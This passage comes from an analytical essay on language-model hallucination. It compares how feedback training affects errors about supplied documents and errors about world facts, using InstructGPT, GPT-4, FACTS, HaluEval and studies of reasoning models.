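The published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, set different standards for the two kinds of error. In tasks such as summarization, an output should use only information from the input. For claims about the world, raters were to look for "clearly false information", such as a statement that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. A rater who followed these rules literally would penalize any unsupported addition to a summary, but would penalize a false date in an answer about a little-known bridge only if it was obviously wrong.

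The same instructions also discouraged information of "questionable authenticity", so the difference is not absolute. They told raters to penalize unrequested context but made an exception for facts about the world. If a customer asked for a polite reply to an email, the output should not claim that the sender is free next weekend, but an added general fact could be acceptable. The instructions for training changed during the project, so raters may not have followed the same rules when they supplied the comparisons. If they did, OpenAI had built part of the predicted difference into the task by asking for a stricter check on claims about documents than on claims about the world.

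The share of closed-domain prompts also fell between the stages, from 27.4 per cent of the labelled prompts in the supervised stage to 19.4 per cent in reward model training. But the reward model had many more prompts in total, so it was probably still trained on more closed-domain ones, roughly 6,400 compared with 3,500 in the supervised stage. A lack of examples is therefore not a convincing explanation for InstructGPT's higher error rate.

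The other prompts may have mattered more. Nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data asked for open-ended writing, such as advertisements or stories, where users often want invented detail. A model rewarded for such detail could also add it to summaries. This is a guess, because OpenAI didn't test it and some supervised demonstrations also involved creative writing.

### Myths as a test of knowledge about the world

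TruthfulQA is a poor test of the claim that raters can't check facts about the world, because its questions are about well-known myths. A rater may already know, for example, that coughing doesn't treat a heart attack. TruthfulQA has few questions about obscure facts, so a model could improve on it without improving at all on those facts.

A model can also do well on these questions without learning anything new. GPT-3's pretraining data probably contained both the myth and the correction, and feedback training could make it give the correction more often. OpenAI similarly described feedback training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had. The company estimated that the process used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of pretraining, and said that this limited what new capabilities it could teach.

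Raters may also have rewarded a general style that suits this test. OpenAI told them to reward humility about uncertain claims, and its researchers suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, its answer to a question about firing a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed began with a statement that there is no way to predict the result accurately. The popular answer on this test is usually a myth, so caution helps a model avoid false statements and could raise its score for truth even if raters had never seen a question about that myth.

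InstructGPT also made mistakes about the world that any rater would have caught. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that there was no hard scientific evidence for this, but did not reject the premise. The researchers suspected that such errors survived because few training prompts contained false premises. If so, raters could have recognized the error but rarely saw it during training.

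### Reading comprehension after the comparison stage

SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, also provides evidence on whether the comparison stage made models worse at using a document. The model answers questions from a paragraph and should reply "Not in background" if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples and then with four example paragraphs in the prompt.

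| SQuADv2 score (F1) | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Plain PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| With examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

Without examples, plain PPO scored 14 points below the supervised model and more than 20 below GPT-3. These gaps may be further evidence that the comparison stage damaged faithfulness, but they may also arise because models trained to please raters write fuller answers. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, and penalizes extra words. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "people aged 25 to 44", the answer is faithful and contains all three expected words, but it scores 75 out of 100 because two of its five words are extra.

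The examples in the prompt show the model what format to use, so they should reduce this problem. Plain PPO gained about 8 points from them but still trailed the supervised model by 14. So format is probably not the only cause, unless plain PPO kept to its own style despite the examples. The scores also don't distinguish answers that contradict the paragraph from answers that pick the wrong phrase.

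InstructGPT did much better than plain PPO, and with examples it matched GPT-3. The two versions had the same raters and reward model, so the recovery came from the web text. OpenAI also tried raising β on the smallest model, but even a penalty 100 times the normal one did not fully restore the scores. Training on the comparisons alone seems to have made the model worse at this kind of reading, although the raters could have checked the answers against the short documents in front of them.

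## Errors about the world before and after feedback training

Studies that compare a model before and after feedback training disagree about whether its answers about the world improved at all, partly because some test myths and others test obscure facts. Many raters know the truth about the myths in TruthfulQA, on which InstructGPT improved, but few know obscure facts such as the area of a Russian lake. If the verification-failure account is correct, feedback training should have improved answers about familiar facts more than those about facts a rater would have to look up.

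### Short factual questions

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in a competition on short facts. The models had to answer from memory, without a search engine, on areas, seating capacities, land borders, stock exchange listings, award winners and the cities where people died. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1 as a base model and 0.568 after instruction tuning.

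An area or capacity counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true value, and lists of names could earn partial credit. Nearly a fifth of the questions had no valid answer, such as one asking in which city a living person died. An empty answer earned full marks on those questions and nothing on the others. The error rate in the last column below is a perfect score minus the actual score, which is only approximate for lists.

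| Type of fact | Base score | Tuned score | Odds ratio for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.820 | 0.617 | 2.8 |
| Seating capacity | 0.316 | 0.160 | 2.4 |
| Stock exchange | 0.872 | 0.784 | 1.9 |
| City of death | 0.570 | 0.480 | 1.4 |
| Award winners | 0.338 | 0.271 | 1.4 |
| Land borders | 0.958 | 0.946 | 1.3 |

Borders and areas fit the prediction. A rater probably knows some of Germany's neighbours and can find the rest on a map, but would have to look up the area of Lake Vygozero. However, raters would also have to look up most award winners and the cities where most people died. Scores on those questions fell by more points than the score for borders, but the odds of an error rose only slightly more than they did for borders. The largest losses were on exact numbers, so the precision an answer requires may matter more than how obscure the fact is.

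The gap also reflects how the researchers questioned the models. They had the base model complete unfinished sentences and kept answers that recurred across many attempts, but they questioned the tuned model through a chat interface and used a separate system to choose its answers. When they ran the sentence-completion system on both versions, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower for two sizes of Gemma 3, 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo, and the same for Gemma 2 27B. The loss therefore depends on the model and how its developer tuned it. These results also don't separate the effects of supervised training from those of training on raters' comparisons, so they can't show whether raters' choices caused any of the loss.

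Khalil and Mourad concluded that Gemma 3 had forgotten facts. In a smaller test on areas, they asked each question 8 to 12 times. The base model gave the correct answer at least once for 95 per cent of questions, but the tuned model did so for only 69 per cent. The missing answers were not necessarily forgotten, because a model that gives the correct answer 5 per cent of the time will fail to give it in twelve attempts more than half the time.

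Further training can also make facts easier to recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models specifically for factual recall, and raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, by about 15 percentage points. Scores also rose when the training and test questions came from different collections, including SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions, so the models weren't just memorizing answers to the test questions. Reinforcement learning does not inevitably damage recall, and its effect probably depends a great deal on what it rewards.

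*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about how characteristics are distributed in real populations. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, including Gemma 3 27B, the tuned version did as well as the base model or better overall, although Gemma did worse on some individual tasks. Gemma's loss on lake areas therefore cannot be generalized to its knowledge as a whole.

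### Conflicting results on common myths

TruthfulQA gives conflicting results for later models. In Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 33 per cent for the base model to 57 per cent for the finished chat model at 7 billion parameters, and from 50 to 64 per cent at 70 billion. The models wrote free-form answers, which automatic judges scored, and declining to answer counted against them. The increases include the effect of both training stages.

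OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the model was much better after feedback training. OpenAI said it hadn't checked whether the feedback data included material from TruthfulQA, so some of the gain could reflect exposure to the test questions.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell after training on human preferences, by 25 per cent on average across four models and two training methods. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Each model first went through a supervised stage, in which it learned to imitate the preferred responses,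 and then through either PPO or DPO. The supervised stage caused most of the fall.

This is a relative decrease, for example from 32 to 24 per cent. Guessing would score between 20 and 25 per cent on questions with four or five options, so a small model's accuracy may not have much room to fall.

The supervised stage also differed from InstructGPT's. The models imitated responses that a language model had written, and people had only chosen between them. The responses came from general conversations, and nobody had selected them for factual accuracy. Imitating them may therefore have taught the models a conversational style but made them less accurate. Raters' failure to penalize false answers in the comparison stage can't explain a loss of accuracy that was already there when that stage began.

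Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect how the models answered rather than a loss of knowledge. The models had to repeat the correct option, and one base model failed to repeat any option about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't report this failure rate for the trained models. In their sample answer to a question about whether the living outnumber the dead, the model put the number of one option in front of the text of another. If conversational training made models worse at copying options, accuracy could fall even if they were no worse at identifying the right answer.

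Llama 2's training and the Pythia experiment differ in model size, data and answer format, so TruthfulQA scores alone aren't enough to tell which difference reversed the result. The Llama 2 and GPT-4 results show that feedback training can substantially improve answers about myths, but not that it will do so with every dataset and method.

### Errors by subject

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark of 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and, in an "open domain" category, facts from Wikipedia. To find difficult questions, the researchers generated three ChatGPT answers to each candidate question and kept those whose answers differed most. They used 1,000 of these questions to test the effects of training. GPT-4 split each free-text answer into factual statements and judged whether they were true, agreeing with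 human annotators more than 91 per cent of the time in every subject.

The experiment started with two instruction-tuned models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. The table shows the share of answers with at least one false statement, before and after further training that the researchers called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Subject | Alpaca, before → after | Odds ratio | Vicuna, before → after | Odds ratio |
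|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 0.66 | 72.6% → 70.9% | 0.92 |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 0.85 | 73.1% → 70.3% | 0.87 |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 0.96 | 49.5% → 48.5% | 0.96 |
| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 0.48 | 70.8% → 68.3% | 0.89 |
| Open domain | 65.3% → 55.3% | 0.66 | 64.5% → 53.8% | 0.64 |

The researchers concluded that training helped most in biomedicine and the open domain and did little in science. Only the open-domain improvement was large for both models. GPT-4, rather than human raters, supplied the comparisons. It listed the false statements in an answer and rewrote the answer up to five times, and the reward model learned to prefer the corrected version. The smaller effect in science therefore does not confirm that human raters can't check specialist claims.

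GPT-4 may have been worse at noticing errors in science, which would resemble a rater's failure to check facts. But GPT-4 also counted the errors in the finished models' answers, so it could miss the same false claims in the test that it missed in training. The two 7-billion-parameter models may also have lacked the knowledge to give a better answer. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

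The trained models wrote shorter answers, which could account for part of the improvement. But in the open domain, the average share of statements that were false also fell, from 29.0 to 25.0 per cent for Alpaca and from 30.3 to 25.8 per cent for Vicuna, so length does not fully explain the improvement there. In science, that share rose slightly for Alpaca. Declining to answer did not count as an error, so a model could also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

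### Knowledge of the world and use of documents

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) measured both faithfulness and factuality in base models and their tuned versions. The factuality score averages tests that require models to answer trivia questions, recall facts about obscure people and things, judge statements as true or false, and reject myths. Some tests require free-text answers and others are multiple choice. When a model has to answer from memory, declining to answer counts as an error.

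| Tuned model | Change in faithfulness score | Change in factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Hong and colleagues concluded that tuning generally improved faithfulness but did not consistently improve factuality, and suggested a trade-off between the two. The verification-failure account predicts this pattern. However, the average changes across the seven models are similar, at 1.5 points for faithfulness and 1.1 for factuality. Without Vicuna, the averages are 1.9 and −0.6, so the apparent difference depends heavily on one model.

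Only the two Llama 2-Chat models learned from human raters' comparisons. Factuality improved more in the smaller model, and faithfulness improved more in the larger one. Zephyr learned from a language model's comparisons, and the others learned mainly by imitation. The table shows that tuned models often follow documents better without becoming more factually accurate, but it provides little evidence that human comparisons caused this pattern.

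The faithfulness score also covers more than closed-domain errors. It includes a test of whether models follow detailed instructions, which instruction tuning directly trains. For summaries, it measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. A model can improve on both measures without making fewer false claims about a document.

### Confidence and calibration

After feedback training, a model may give as many correct answers as before, but its confidence may become a less reliable indication of which answers are correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability are correct.

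OpenAI measured how closely GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to each option, and there was no option to abstain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points for the base model to 7.4 for the finished model.

Feedback training hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy on a separate set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and the finished model averaged 74.0 per cent. The training did improve GPT-4's answers about myths, but it also made the model's probabilities less reliable.

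Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the result to answers in the model's own words. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. The base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, as did having the base models reason before they answered.

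Their explanation starts with how base models learn. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right only 60 per cent of the time. It would predict text better if it gave its favoured answers slightly less probability. Pretraining should produce this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to write. Reinforcement learning optimizes a reward rather than predictive accuracy, so it does not tend to correct overconfidence in this way.

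Feedback training can make a model miscalibrated even if every rater knows every answer, as the earlier equations show. Suppose a base model has two possible answers to each question in a group. It gives its favoured answer 70 per cent of the time, and that answer is correct for 70 per cent of the questions. Raters always choose the correct answer, but the reward model can't distinguish the questions where the favoured answer is wrong, so it learns only that the favoured answer wins 70 per cent of comparisons. With β = 1, training squares the odds of the favoured answer, raising its probability from 70 to 84 per cent. The model is now overconfident by 14 percentage points, but its error rate has fallen from 42 to 36 per cent because it gives the likelier answer more often.

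GPT-4's loss of calibration therefore doesn't establish that raters missed errors, or even that errors became more common. But it does affect when a model abstains. If a developer wants a model to decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent, the base model in this example would decline and the trained one would answer.

### Familiar and obscure facts

The tests differ in their questions, their answer formats and their treatment of abstention. The table describes abstention on questions that have an answer.

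| Study | Facts tested | Format | Abstention | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalil and Mourad | Mostly obscure | Free text | Counts as an error | Worse, or unchanged for one model |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Myths | Free text | True but not informative | Better |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on TruthfulQA | Myths | Multiple choice | Not offered | Better |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on exams | Academic and professional | Multiple choice | Not offered | Almost unchanged |
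| *More RLHF, More Trust?* | Myths | Multiple choice | Not offered | Worse |
| *The Dawn After the Dark* | General and specialist | Free text | Not an error | Fewer errors, depending on subject |
| Hong and colleagues | Mixed | Both | Counts as an error in questions from memory | Mixed |

Comparing results for the same model removes some of these differences. GPT-4 improved much more on myths than on exams. Llama 2 7B gained 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA in Meta's test, but only 2.4 points on Hong and colleagues' factuality score, which includes trivia and obscure facts. Both comparisons fit the account's prediction, but neither is close to conclusive, because exams also test reasoning and the two Llama 2 scores come from different kinds of test. Feedback training might also improve answers about myths more easily because the model has already seen the correct answer many times.

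None of the comparisons in the table sorts a model's answers from before and after training by how well known the facts are. *The Dawn After the Dark* sorts answers this way, but only for models that had already been trained. The researchers ranked 5,000 people, places and other subjects by how often they appeared in Wikipedia, divided them into ten groups, and asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 100 from each group. Both models made the fewest errors about the most frequent group and had relatively high error rates for most of the rest. The results don't show whether training widened this gap, because they don't include the base models' answers, and the base models could have had the same difficulty with rare subjects.

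*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that feedback training damages knowledge of rare facts. It attributes this to reward models trained mostly on common subjects, and suggests that models learn to answer obscure questions generically or to abstain. Abstention lowers the error rate in HaluEval 2.0, but earns no credit in Khalil and Mourad's test when an answer exists. A model could therefore make fewer false claims about obscure facts and still appear to have less knowledge.

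*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of Tülu, a public training recipe, on questions that a model should decline to answer. The model generally got better at abstaining, mostly during the supervised and direct preference optimization (DPO) stages, then got worse during a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The improvement during DPO doesn't fit the expectation that training on preference comparisons discourages abstention, but a language model supplied most of Tülu's comparisons, so the result may be weak evidence about human raters.

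Training that rewards only correct final answers can still teach false claims about the world. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. If the answer is correct, the reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning, including those the model later retracts. Across six models and two datasets, training made the models on average 4.83 percentage points more likely to pick their own earlier false statements in a multiple-choice test. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements about questions not used in training. The effect was generally strongest on the questions the models found hardest.

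## Both kinds of error in models from GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI published separate results for the two kinds of error when it released GPT-4 in 2023. On the company's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain errors, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The verification-failure account predicts a difference in this direction. But OpenAI used different training methods to reduce the two kinds of error, and the extra data on closed-domain errors came from GPT-4 itself rather than from human raters.

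### What the two scores measured

OpenAI built its open-domain test from real answers that someone had flagged as not factual. It also reports a 19-point gain on nine internal factuality tests, which is probably the same result. Full marks on those tests meant every answer agreed with a person's ideal response, so a vague or incomplete answer could presumably lose marks as well as a false one.

People can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened probably doesn't know, and may accept a wrong answer such as 1927. A test made from flagged answers may therefore leave out many false claims that nobody questioned. GPT-4 could have improved by 19 points on the kinds of errors people flagged and by much less on those they missed.

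OpenAI does not give the starting rate of closed-domain errors, so nobody outside the company can calculate their odds ratio. The missing figure may not matter much, because a 29-point fall gives an odds ratio of 0.30 or less from any starting rate. The 19-point fall in open-domain errors gives a ratio that low only if the error rate started below about 31 per cent or above about 88 per cent. OpenAI designed the factuality tests to be difficult, so GPT-3.5 probably failed more than 31 per cent of the time. If the scores can be read as error rates, closed-domain errors therefore probably fell more by odds ratio too.

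### Two training procedures

For open-domain errors, OpenAI used user-flagged ChatGPT answers and extra human comparisons. Raters were more likely than usual to find an error in the flagged answers, but the training was limited to errors that a user had already noticed. OpenAI doesn't say what help the raters had in finding the truth.

For closed-domain errors, GPT-4 generated the comparisons in four steps:

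1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations. If it finds none, there is nothing to correct.
3. GPT-4 receives the list as well, and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 looks for hallucinations in the new answer. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a comparison. If it finds some, the process repeats, up to five times.

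Suppose GPT-4 summarizes the bridge item and writes that the closure lasted six days. In the second step it compares the summary with the item and lists "six days" as an error, and in the third it changes this to "six hours". The two summaries may be otherwise identical, so a reward model trained on this pair gets a much clearer signal than from a rater's choice between two summaries that also differ in length, style and coverage.

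OpenAI mixed these pairs into the reward model's training data. In the earlier toy model, the pairs behave like a rater who has a detection rate of 1 for errors GPT-4 can find and never chooses the invented version for its appeal. When GPT-4 overlooks an error, the procedure produces either no comparison or one in which the "clean" answer still contains the mistake.

The closed-domain improvement is therefore poor evidence that human raters catch errors about documents. It does suggest that such errors are easier to check in general, since GPT-4 had the source text in its prompt and needed no outside knowledge. Li and colleagues' HaluEval 2.0 experiment later applied similar steps to questions about the world, where GPT-4 had to know the facts to find the errors.

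The measurement may also have overstated the benefit of the training. OpenAI used GPT-4 both to find hallucinations for the training data and as an automatic classifier in the closed-domain test. If GPT-4 consistently missed some kind of unsupported claim, the training wouldn't correct it and the classifier wouldn't count it. OpenAI also used human evaluation, which could have caught some of these errors, but it doesn't report separate scores for the two methods.

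### Differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Both finished models in the comparison had feedback training, so the results cannot isolate what the comparison stage added. The two also had different base models. GPT-4's base model, which had no feedback training, was already far ahead of GPT-3.5 on standard tests, according to scores OpenAI published. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension and arithmetic and supplies a paragraph with each question, it scored 80.9 against GPT-3.5's 64.1. On the academic questions of MMLU, it scored 86.4 per cent against 70.0.

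These tests don't count hallucinations, but a model that reads a paragraph more accurately will probably misstate it less often, and one that knows more will probably make fewer false claims. Better pretraining could therefore account for a large part of both improvements. There is no way to subtract its effect, because OpenAI withheld details of how it built GPT-4's datasets and trained the model.

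It would have been more informative to compare OpenAI's early version of GPT-4, which was trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which included later safety training. OpenAI reports that its work on hallucination raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30 per cent for an earlier version to around 60 per cent, but it gives no such figure for closed-domain errors.

OpenAI also warned that GPT-4's mistakes were often more convincing than those of earlier models, because they were stated in an authoritative tone or surrounded by accurate detail. Raters would find such mistakes harder to catch in the next round of comparisons, whether or not they had a document to check against.

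### Documents and memory in the FACTS suite

By late 2025, researchers could compare many developers' models on both kinds of task. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released the FACTS suite, four benchmarks of factual accuracy. One tests answers based on a supplied document, and another tests answers from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmarks and reports results for 15 models.

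The document test, FACTS Grounding, uses prompts from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). People wrote the prompts, which request summaries, rewritten documents or answers to questions, based on texts about subjects such as finance, medicine and law. Each prompt includes an instruction to use only the supplied text, so an unsupported addition is a closed-domain error in OpenAI's sense. Automatic judges assess whether the long response fits both the document and the request, so a response can fail without making a false or unsupported claim.

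The memory test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The model answers without a search engine. The researchers chose less common topics within subjects that interest many users, and kept only questions that five openly available models had all answered incorrectly. Three people then checked each answer on the web, and a Wikipedia page had to confirm it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, grades each response as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unclear.

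The table gives results for eight of the models, in percentages. The last column is 100 minus the correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few unclear cases.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory | Abstained | Wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 |
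| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 7.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 |

GPT-5 mini had the second-lowest accuracy of the 15 models on the memory test but gave the fewest wrong answers, because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. Declining to answer is not an open-domain error as defined here, so GPT-5 mini did best by that measure.

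Whether abstentions count as failures changes which kind of error looks more common. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher on the document test than on the memory test, as the verification-failure account might suggest. But if abstentions don't count as failures, nine of the 15 failed more often with a document than from memory.

Neither count compares the two skills fairly. A document response makes many claims, and a single unsupported claim can spoil the response, while a memory answer is usually one name or number. The memory questions are also ones that other models had already failed. A different selection of questions could easily reverse the order.

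In the FACTS tasks, errors in answers from memory are quicker to check than errors in answers based on a document, which is the reverse of the usual assumption. The documents can be as long as 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, and a person would need more than an hour and a half to read one of that length. A rater can confirm each memory answer on one Wikipedia page, and with a search engine could probably check several before finishing one of the longer documents.

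#### Successive versions of the same model

New versions did not always improve on both tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but 5 points lower with a document. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1 with a document and about 3 points lower from memory. It also abstained half as often, and its rate of wrong answers from memory rose from about 37 to 56 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower than GPT-5 with a document and 13 points lower from memory.

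If improvements in training had mainly reduced the errors that are easy to check against a document, the document score should have risen more steadily. But a single release may change the base model, the training data and how long the model reasons before it answers. The three pairs show that the two skills can change independently, but they don't show why.

The best scores had risen slightly by March 2026. In a newsletter that month, Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.17 per cent, up from a best score of 74.2 in December, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the memory test with 78.93 per cent, up from 76.4. These gains are about the size of the margin of error that Cheng and colleagues give for a single model, roughly 2 points either way, and different models lead the two tests. The figures do not show that the leading models were improving faster with documents than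 from memory.

The tests could also favour Google's models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a search tool, drafted the answers to the memory questions, and the researchers kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page supported Gemini's answer. However, people later checked the answers, and a panel of judge models from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same rankings as Gemini judging alone.

#### Answers with a search engine

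A third FACTS test gives every model the same search engine. Answering a question often takes several steps, as in finding the earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The researchers removed any questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

With a search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to about 10 per cent of these questions, Gemini 3 Pro to 12 per cent and GPT-5 to 13 per cent. On the other set of questions, which they answered from memory, their rates were 56, 22 and 31 per cent respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 thus had by far the highest rate of wrong answers from memory but the lowest with a search engine. Because the two sets contain different questions, the change in rates is not an exact measure of the effect of searching.

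A product with search may make few open-domain errors even if training did nothing to correct the model's memory. Search also makes the two kinds of error harder to separate. The model can give a false answer because it misread a page or because it found no useful page and answered from memory, and the final score doesn't distinguish the two.

### Other ways of counting

HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, measures in three ways the errors models make when answering from memory. Agnimo and colleagues describe its tasks and use them alongside RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported passages in models' responses to supplied texts. They count a RAGTruth response as wrong if it contains at least one marked passage.

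One HalluLens task asks short questions based on Wikipedia and another asks about things that do not exist, where the model should reject the premise. A third asks for a long answer, which a language model splits into separate claims and checks against Wikipedia. The score for the long answer combines two quantities:

> precision = supported claims / all claims
>
> recall = supported claims / 32, up to a maximum of 1
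>
> score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. An answer with only eight claims, all supported, scores 0.40, even though it contains no errors and the first contains four. The RAGTruth measure instead penalizes longer responses, as OpenAI's closed-domain measure for InstructGPT did. A model that learned to write longer answers could therefore appear to become more accurate about the world and less faithful to documents, even if the share of its claims that are true stayed the same.

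Agnimo and colleagues ran the HalluLens and RAGTruth tests on three older models (two versions of Llama 2-Chat and one of Mistral 7B) to find out whether signs of a model's uncertainty, such as low probabilities for its own words, coincide with its errors. They tried 46 measures of uncertainty. The link between uncertainty and error was often weak and varied widely between tasks and models, so a developer can't count on one measure to catch both kinds of error.

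Models with similar overall scores can also differ in which prompts make them hallucinate. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit prompts with source texts to make a target model hallucinate. They gave 200 of the edited prompts to five models, and another model rated the severity of the hallucinations from 0 to 100. Each of the five was rated at least 80 on between 107 and 114 prompts, so their overall results were nearly the same. But the correlation between any two models' ratings across the prompts was only 0.04 to 0.19, so how severely one model hallucinated on a prompt was a poor predictor of how severely another would.

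Some of the edits changed the task, for example by removing the instruction to rely on the source or by asking for details the source lacked. The researchers used a model to screen out such prompts, but 89 of the 219 responses to the remaining prompts still contained unsupported claims, so unfair prompts did not cause all the failures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost identical scores on FACTS Grounding, but they may make errors on quite different documents, and training may have fixed different errors in each.

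### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with an automatic reward for a correct final answer. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the answer with a known solution. This training does not involve a rater's opinion of the text.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) report much more hallucination in six reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts on TruthfulQA, HalluQA, and a question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark in which a model picks the factually correct answer of two. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other four reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

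Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes these errors, because the reward does not depend on whether the steps are true. Atmakuru and Goyal later found that such training can reinforce false statements in the reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

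#### Three mathematical arguments

Li and Ng add three arguments about a reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first concerns noise. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of its learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p). They describe this variance as extremely high when p is small, but p(1 − p) actually shrinks towards zero. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average signal, which is

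> (1 − p) / p

This ratio is 1 when p is one half and 99 when p is 1 per cent. When a model nearly always gets a question wrong, most attempts give it no training signal and a rare success gives it a large one, so its training is unstable.

The second argument is that the model must keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, which raises the risk of false statements. The third is that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, training has no correct answer to reward, so the error remains.

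The third argument explains why an error might survive, but not why errors should become more common. All three arguments also concern reinforcement learning, but four of the six reasoning models had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, without going through reinforcement learning themselves. They may have picked up its habits, including false steps, but the reward can't have affected them directly. Li and Ng's comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a style of reasoning can come with more errors, and weaker evidence that this reward produces them.

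#### Reasoning with and without a document

Li and Ng's tests did not supply documents, so they cover only open-domain errors. The FACTS results cover both kinds, and they don't show that reasoning models always do worse on either. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 9 points lower on the document test than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. On the memory questions, o3 scored about 6 points higher and gave slightly fewer wrong answers. A smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, had the lowest document score of the 15 models, 29.3 per cent, and gave wrong answers to about 69 per cent of the memory questions.

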